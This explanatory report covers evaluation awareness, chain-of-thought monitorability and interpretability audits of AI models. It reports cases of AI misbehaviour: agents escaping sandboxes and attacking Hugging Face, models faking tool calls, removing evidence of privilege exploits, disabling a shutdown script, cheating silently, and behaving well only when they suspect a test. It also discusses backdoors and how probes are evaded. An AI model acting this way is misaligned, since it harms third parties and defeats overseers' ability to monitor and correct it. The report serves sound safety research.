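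Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

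Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulated one can behave the same way outside a test. Evaluation awareness is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a clean result than to dismiss a failure.

### Can a finite test show that a model is aligned?

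Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, published in February, turns the problem into a formal argument. A model's behaviour depends on its interaction so far, *h*, and on a signal, *z*, which carries some information about whether this is a test. An evaluation observes a finite set of interactions. Two hypotheses about the model, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under an evaluation if they give every possible set of results the same probability:

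*P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of results D*

Suppose model A always follows the rules, while model B follows them whenever *z* indicates a test and sometimes breaks them otherwise. If *z* indicates a test throughout the evaluation, A and B produce each result with the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart, however many such trials are run. Santos-Grueiro concludes that compliance in a finite test shows only that a model is one of the models that comply under those conditions.

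To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using only ordinary supervised training. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied the same intent.

The experiment shows that a model like B is possible, not that it is likely to arise by accident. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 79% chance that its model is A, a 1% chance that it is B, and a 20% chance that it is a third model, C, which misbehaves even in tests. A long evaluation with no misbehaviour practically rules out C, which raises the probabilities of A and B to 98.75% and 1.25%. The test removes most of the original risk but does not distinguish A from B, so the developer's confidence that the model is not B depends entirely on other evidence.

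The argument also depends on how reliably B recognises tests. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with testing, but a weak signal would not make A and B indistinguishable. If B recognises 99% of tests and breaks the rules in a tenth of the rest, it fails in 0.1% of trials. An evaluation with 3,000 independent trials would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. B remains hidden only if it almost never mistakes a test for real use, or if it misbehaves so rarely that few evaluations would be large enough to catch it.

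A further assumption is that the evidence comes only from a finite evaluation. Developers can also observe a model in use, where frequent misbehaviour will eventually leave a record. This does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible or nobody notices it. They can also build tests from real tasks, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Finally, the result concerns alignment across all possible interactions, and few practical decisions require proof of that. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and put an upper bound on how often they occur under specified conditions, but argues that verifying alignment itself would require information beyond inputs and outputs. Evidence from a model's internals could provide some of that information, although work on circuits has shown that such evidence can be ambiguous too.

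### What written reasoning adds

An agent's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), can sometimes distinguish two models that take the same actions. If model B writes that it will follow the rules because this looks like a test, a reader can tell it from model A. Developers therefore often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called CoT monitoring a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity.

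Two tests in the study of GPT-6 Astra show how much reasoning text can help in detecting misbehaviour. The model reviewed transcripts, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1.5% of harmless ones. It caught 99% of cases when it could see both reasoning and actions, but only 54% when it could see actions alone.

A model's written reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful to its computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing out the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow the reasoning. They therefore care more about monitorability, which is whether a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from the text. Reasoning can fail this test because it leaves out relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it.

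*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, measures monitorability by multiplying two rates:

*score = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases cleared*

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, because no harmless case is cleared. The score depends on the monitor and the property being tested as well as the model's written reasoning, so a high score for detecting sandbagging does not show that the same reasoning would reveal a plan to deceive a user. It also does not show that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from internal computation to written reasoning to an external monitor, and notes that each link has its own limits.

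AISI's study of cheating illustrates these limits, because models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor reading the reasoning could have caught those cases, but a model's failure to mention cheating was not evidence that it had behaved well.

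### Why written reasoning is losing value

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, because it can read those steps and build on them. When a problem is too hard to solve without these steps, the model has to put some of its working into text, where a monitor can see it. As models learn to do more without writing, the text can leave out more of the important steps.

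This ability has grown quickly. According to 凤凰网科技's report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes on a wider range of tasks only by the end of the decade. The same researchers then estimated that GPT-6 Astra had reached 15 to 40 minutes on those tasks.

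AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

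Developers report the same trend. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. GPT-6 Astra's model card later reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, as The Stack noted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies the causes by measuring what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

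Wang and colleagues found that models do more without written reasoning when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning. Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of initial training, so developers cannot easily avoid this cause. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and urges every leading developer to publish the relevant figures.

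Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method does not train the model against a monitor, which could teach it to write reasoning that only looks harmless. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from other models. These results show that developers can recover some lost monitorability, but reasoning that predicts an answer well may still leave out why the model chose it.

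AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A bad plan that takes many steps is more likely to appear in the model's written reasoning than a brief decision to take a shortcut. But models can do increasing amounts of planning without writing it down, and AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

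## What does looking inside a model add to behavioural tests?

As models put less of their reasoning into words, developers have more reason to examine activations. But a tool for doing this helps an investigator only if it reveals something that prompts, transcripts and written reasoning do not. Researchers can measure this by giving two investigators the same task and letting only one use the tool. The results depend heavily on whether the task is to search for an unknown behaviour, predict what a model will do, detect a known property or rule out a problem, since each makes different demands on a tool.

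### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to hide some behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

Human teams are scarce and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either example conversations or fictional documents that describe the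 model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version taught a model to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

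| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural, but without the helper model, which writes and runs many varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. The worst tool in the table is steering, which works on the model's internals. It adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while the model runs, in this case one that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

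Internal tools helped on one type of model. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

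Extra information can hurt because an agent has to decide what to do with it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that faked its solutions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that more capable agents may narrow it. Their results therefore depend on both how much information each tool supplied and how well one agent used it.

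Comparing an internal tool only with ordinary chat can also make it look more valuable than it is. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools that used a helper model.

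Planted behaviours are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how well interpretability tools work on models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how researchers trained them. Sometimes the behaviour barely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Investigators may therefore find nothing in the other six even if their methods are sound.

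Behavioural tools have also failed in some of these games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and others in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what would happen if the circumstances changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

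In one case, researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were causing the error.

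An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for unexpected behaviours like this one in Gemma's responses to 4,714 prompts, most from real conversations. It typically ran 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. They removed vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

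Another model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its input was either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the results of up to five uses of one internal tool. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
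|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. Allowing more uses of each tool did not help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings.

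The interpretability tools changed the predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions at that point referred to famous streamers, and from these Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. From the transcript alone, Opus had noticed that "xqc" appeared only as that default, and had leaned towards the right answer.

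NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. When a description did not connect the two, Opus tended to conclude that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

This helps explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Planted content, like the secret words that NLAs revealed, can show up in activations without appearing in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake about the function was already in the prompt, so the investigator had to work out which of many ordinary features mattered.

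Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and activation patching because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the model was supposed to predict. The results are therefore evidence against the usefulness of reading activations, but they do not measure how useful interventions are. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

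Anyone who can run the model can also try the edit, and a full investigation cost only about $1.90 in fees for Claude. Karvonen and colleagues agree that scoring well on their test has no practical use in itself. They regard it as a trial for cases where no clean experiment exists, such as deciding whether a model's unstated suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool in those cases if it fails to identify causes they can check. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a suspicion that never appears in the transcript is more like a planted secret than a misleading parameter name.

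Asking a model to predict its own behaviour did not provide inside information either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did when trained on the same data.

### Raising hypotheses about ordinary behaviour

Even an unreliable tool can give investigators ideas worth checking, but this is less useful if they could easily have had those ideas without it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs were needed in four published cases where they had suggested why Claude behaved as it did, including its habit of answering English prompts in other languages.

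They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predated the NLA work, and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. In every case, the explanation the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the language switching, both models could guess that the training data contained English prompts with responses in another language.

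The NLA was therefore not the only way to reach these ideas, but its description of the activations may still help an investigator with five guesses decide which to pursue first. The people who wrote the summaries also knew the answers, which may have influenced which details they included. Four cases are too few to show how often a tool suggests something that a strong model would miss.

Internal tools may have a clearer advantage when nobody has noticed a behaviour that needs explaining. Researchers using sparse autoencoders to study false answers found, without looking for them, latents that seemed to indicate whether a model had any information about a person or thing. When the researchers steered models with these latents, the models gave made-up facts about things they had no information about, or answered easy questions with "I don't know". These changes confirmed that the latents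 affected behaviour.

### Detecting a known property

Investigators who already know what they are looking for can use a probe. An early example is the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic described in 2024. The researchers trained these models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off, and it survived safety training. Probes on the activations could detect when such a model was switching to the harmful behaviour. The researchers could check the probes because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger.

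A probe can also succeed where tools that produce text fail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had received a hint about the answer to a question. A linear probe could find information about the hint in the activations, but three tools that describe activations in words all failed to turn this information into text that a monitoring model could use. In one setting, an activation oracle's descriptions made the monitor slightly worse than its baseline. Different tools also produced largely different descriptions of the same activation.

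Training a probe is an easier task, because the training examples specify which difference to detect. But the probe detects nothing else, and may detect something narrower than its makers intended. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could pass a test made up of such cases and still miss strategic deception.

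Probes may also fail against a model that has learned to avoid them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites experiments by Bailey and others that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A deployed model would not normally have either, but a developer could accidentally produce the same result by training a model against their own probe.

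### Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with less evaluation awareness

The best-documented case in which looking inside a model improved a behavioural test comes from Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's summary of the audit, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. It might therefore have behaved well because it suspected a test.

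Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented Sonnet's suspicion that it was being tested. They found some simply by comparing the activations for a statement that a scenario was fictional with those for a statement that it was real. They then steered the model away from these directions and reran the scenarios. Sonnet mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action in 0% to 5% of cases with most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the activations alone was not enough to cause the change.

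The researchers changed a direction inside the model and observed what the model did, so the evidence is behavioural and doesn't depend on the direction being labelled correctly. It would be hard to get the same evidence by rewriting the prompts, because a model that is good at recognising tests may recognise the improved ones too.

The steering's effect on the model is less certain. According to the DeepMind team's account of the work, several directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests at all without bringing back the misaligned behaviour. Either Sonnet still suspected a test without saying so, or the directions that did change its behaviour also affected something else. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, rather than leading it to hide bad intentions. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet behaved no worse than its predecessor,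 which took the misaligned action about 11% of the time.

### NLAs in the audits of newer Claude models

Anthropic has since used NLAs in audits where the evidence for a reading is harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing summarise two of them. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model's activations seemed to contain reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so a reader of the transcript would have seen no sign of it.

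This kind of finding could justify using an internal tool, but Bazzani and Mossing describe no behavioural test that confirmed it. One possible test is to tell the model that nobody will grade its work and see whether the work changes. Without such a test, the descriptions could reflect assumptions built into the verbaliser about what a model in training would think about.

In the other case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocuous-looking. The model's actions were strong evidence in themselves and would have given an auditor reason for concern without any internal tool. The NLA descriptions supported concealment over a more innocent explanation,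 such as routine tidying up. Concealment is consistent with the actions, but the actions alone do not prove it.

Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's published audits use internal tools on questions like these because nobody knows the right answer. Without a known answer, it is also hard to judge how much weight the results deserve, and the audits present most of them with caveats.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

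Results like these have changed how some researchers choose their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for a proxy task, a version of the problem that can be measured on today's models. If the problem is that future models may behave differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. The researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

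The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations with few latents, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the tests in which probes on latents did no better than ordinary probes. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than directions from a simple pair of prompts in the work on Sonnet 4.5.

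An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro took this approach. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had planned to use internal methods if necessary, but stopped because these simpler methods had answered the question.

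A common objection is that this strategy rewards any method that beats a baseline, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. Research that needs years to mature would lose every comparison with prompting until then. Proxy tasks also need known answers, and behavioural methods can usually already solve the problems whose answers are known. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

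The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding, as an auditing game or any falsifiable prediction does. The team accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering may succeed, but wants researchers to judge it by what it lets them do. This answers the complaint about narrow metrics better than the one about timing, since a young method may not yet help with any task.

Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, puts less emphasis on objective tasks. Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. The steering experiment began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Choosing steering directions because they produced more misaligned behaviour would have made the result meaningless. Both approaches end by confirming a finding through its effect on what the model does.

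### The evidence after the Hugging Face break-in

Investigations of real incidents show what evidence people rely on when they need answers quickly. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

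METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. OpenAI's technical report describes reviews of written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs.

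Henry searched both reports and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's internals, but the published conclusions do not appear to rely on such work.

The behavioural evidence explained much of what happened. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and why they joined anyway. OpenAI found a likely cause by comparing tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found in an experiment that giving a model the standard ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

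This evidence had two weaknesses that looking inside the models might have helped with. First, some agents aimed to deceive whoever scored them, and METR found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small experiments, and OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Second, the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on agents to analyse them. Those agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was misleading.

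With the weights, investigators could have run the saved transcripts back through the model to recompute its activations. They could then have used a probe to search for signs of deception without relying on the agents' own account. This would have required a probe that works on transcripts of millions of tokens, and the DeepMind team had warned that most existing techniques struggle with long, agentic behaviour.

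METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The direct way to find out is to put the model in those circumstances, so being able to run the model would probably have been more useful than reading its activations. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave no advantage in predicting the result from a transcript.

### Ruling out a hidden problem

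A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know that it has no dangerous hidden behaviour. How often a tool finds planted behaviours gives some idea of how much to trust a search that finds nothing. In AuditBench, even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

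Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If it would find the behaviour only 22.2% of the time, the probability falls to about 8%. Real audits do raise false alarms, so finding nothing lowers the probability by less than this. AuditBench can't measure how often false alarms occur, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to offer guesses.

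Internal tools could catch what behavioural tests miss, which would make it more reassuring when a search finds nothing. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team whom Henry quotes, argues that even a weak method is worth adding if its failures are independent enough of the other methods' failures. If behavioural tools find 58 of 100 hidden behaviours and an internal tool finds 20, the combined total could be anywhere from 58, if the behavioural tools had already found all 20, to 78, if they had found none of them.

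AuditBench does not measure this overlap between internal and behavioural tools, because its agent combined each internal tool with ordinary chat and never with the best behavioural tools. A benchmark that gave the agent both would show whether an auditor who has already used the strongest prompts learns anything more from the activations.

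## Could interpretability replace behavioural benchmarks?

Interpretability would replace behavioural benchmarks if developers could decide whether to release an agent by inspecting its model's internals, without running the agent on any test tasks. Few researchers propose doing this with today's methods. But the usual argument for interpretability is that a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide, and if that is right, benchmarks deserve less weight.

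### The case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists: the answers may be informative, but they aren't reliable. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and weak points in a model's safeguards. In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that such scans would exist within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

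Another reason, given in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is that someone who understands a model's mechanism could in principle work out what it would do in a situation that nobody can test. Similarly, opening a watch that ticks normally can reveal a worn part that will stop it next month. Predicting untested behaviour would be a real advantage, because a benchmark covers only the situations that its designers built.

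Neither essay proposes giving up behavioural tests. Amodei wants safety from several independent sources, one of which is looking inside the model.

The comparison with terrorists also understates what behavioural tests can do, because testers can do more than ask a model questions. They can give it an opportunity to misbehave when it has reason to think nobody is watching. They can question many copies that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies in their answers. They can also edit the model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded that the situation is real. A deceptive model would find it harder to fool testers in these ways than when asked a direct question, though it might still recognise some of the tests.

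### The argument against replacement

Tomašev and colleagues base their claim on the faithfulness and scalability of current methods. A fuller argument against replacement has five premises:

1. Nobody can tell from an explanation what an agent will do until they turn the explanation into a prediction.
2. Explanations cover only part of a model's computation.
3. Failing to find a harmful mechanism does not show that there is none.
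4. Researchers test explanations against behaviour.
5. An agent's results also depend on its tools and environment.

Better methods would weaken some of these premises much more than others.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Researchers who understand a mechanism inside a language model still have to work out how the model will behave, which could take as much computation as running it. Even if they had an explanation complete enough to imply every output, they would have to work through it for each situation they wanted to predict. They would therefore still need a set of tasks like a benchmark's, but would apply them to the explanation instead of the model.

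An explanation saves work when one statement covers many inputs. The proofs about networks that combine rearrangements saved work this way, but those networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, and the proofs still gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. A language model accepts far more inputs, and any behaviour the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

Current tools for reading activations are far from this standard, and in the largest direct test they gave no advantage in predicting what a model would do. Better methods could make predictions easier to make and more accurate, but researchers would still have to make them and check enough of them to know how far to trust the rest.

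### What an explanation leaves out

The premise about partial coverage is the easiest to support today. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can close this gap. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short text could capture what the model does, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. Short explanations also tend to omit rare cases, where risks often arise. For example, a rule that correctly describes 99.9% of an agent's decisions leaves 1,000 in every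 million unexplained.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a long explanation that only computers read, or a short answer to one question. For example, an engineer can sometimes confirm that a program never opens a network connection without understanding the rest of the program. Progress in interpretability is therefore most likely to weaken the premise about coverage.

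### What a failed search leaves open

Partial coverage is one reason a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of absence. Another is that researchers often search a substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than the model itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a substitute can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so the model may contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks.

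Better tools could remove both problems, but the mechanism may not exist yet when an inspector looks for it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older sceptical essay, quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for what to do with one. If the chance came, it might work out a plan using ordinary abilities to reason and to predict people. An inspector who searched beforehand would find those abilities, which every capable model has, but no plan.

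The essay also objects to judging features one at a time, because a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. With complete coverage of a model's features, inspectors might be able to rule out a backdoor or a stored plan, but they would have more trouble ruling out a decision the model has yet to make.

Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. This is a strong reason to want interpretability, although current interpretability methods also do the task badly.

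### Testing explanations against behaviour

Most tests of an interpretability explanation ultimately compare outputs. Researchers score a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's answers, and an auditing tool by whether investigators using it find a behaviour that somebody planted in the model. It would be circular to discard behavioural evidence in favour of a tool that has been validated only by behavioural evidence.

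This premise is too strong as a general claim, though. Researchers can also compare an explanation with the model's activations, as the stricter definition of faithfulness requires. And a method that needs behavioural tests for validation may not need them for every use. Similarly, doctors can validate a scan against biopsies, then use the scan alone on many later patients.

For the same to work with AI, a tool validated on one model would have to stay accurate on the next, and there is little reason to assume it would. Barez and colleagues recommend reassessing earlier analyses whenever developers fine-tune the model. They also warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. A steering direction that stops working produces no error message, so developers notice only if they keep measuring behaviour. Stable tools would need less behavioural testing to validate, but they would still need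 some.

### What the model does not contain

The premise about tools and environment would still hold however far interpretability advanced, because it concerns things outside the model. For example, if someone has planted malicious instructions on a web page, an agent's behaviour may depend on whether it reads that page.

Predicting behaviour from a model's internals is harder when agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that are not necessarily predictable from the properties of each agent. Pricing algorithms, for example, can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by observing the market. Inspecting one such algorithm might reveal only a rule for responding to prices.

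A benchmark that runs one agent alone would miss this too. The premise therefore supports testing whole systems, including several agents together if they will interact in use, rather than relying on existing benchmarks. It also means that "not yet" is too optimistic an answer to whether interpretability could fully replace behavioural benchmarks. Better interpretability methods could close much of the gap in coverage, but a decision about an agent will still need evidence about the system around its model.

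### How much does a clean inspection add?

An inspection can be useful even if it misses most faults. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden fault. An inspection finds 30% of these faults, a behavioural test finds 60%, and neither raises false alarms. The table shows how many faulty models remain among those that pass.

| Checks passed | Faulty models among those that pass | Chance of a hidden fault |
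|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Inspection only | 70 of 970 | 7.2% |
| Behavioural test only | 40 of 940 | 4.3% |
| Both, if the inspection finds only faults that the test also finds | 40 of 940 | 4.3% |
| Both, if each misses faults independently of the other | 28 of 928 | 3.0% |
| Both, if the inspection finds only faults that the test misses | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |

The inspection finds 30 faulty models in every case, but it adds nothing if the behavioural test caught all of them and removes three-quarters of the remaining risk if the test missed all of them. An inspection that found only 10 faulty models, all missed by the test, would leave 30 faulty models among the remaining 930, or 3.2%. It would be more useful than one that found 50 the test had already caught. This is why Tomašev and colleagues make their layered defences depend on the layers having largely uncorrelated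 failures.

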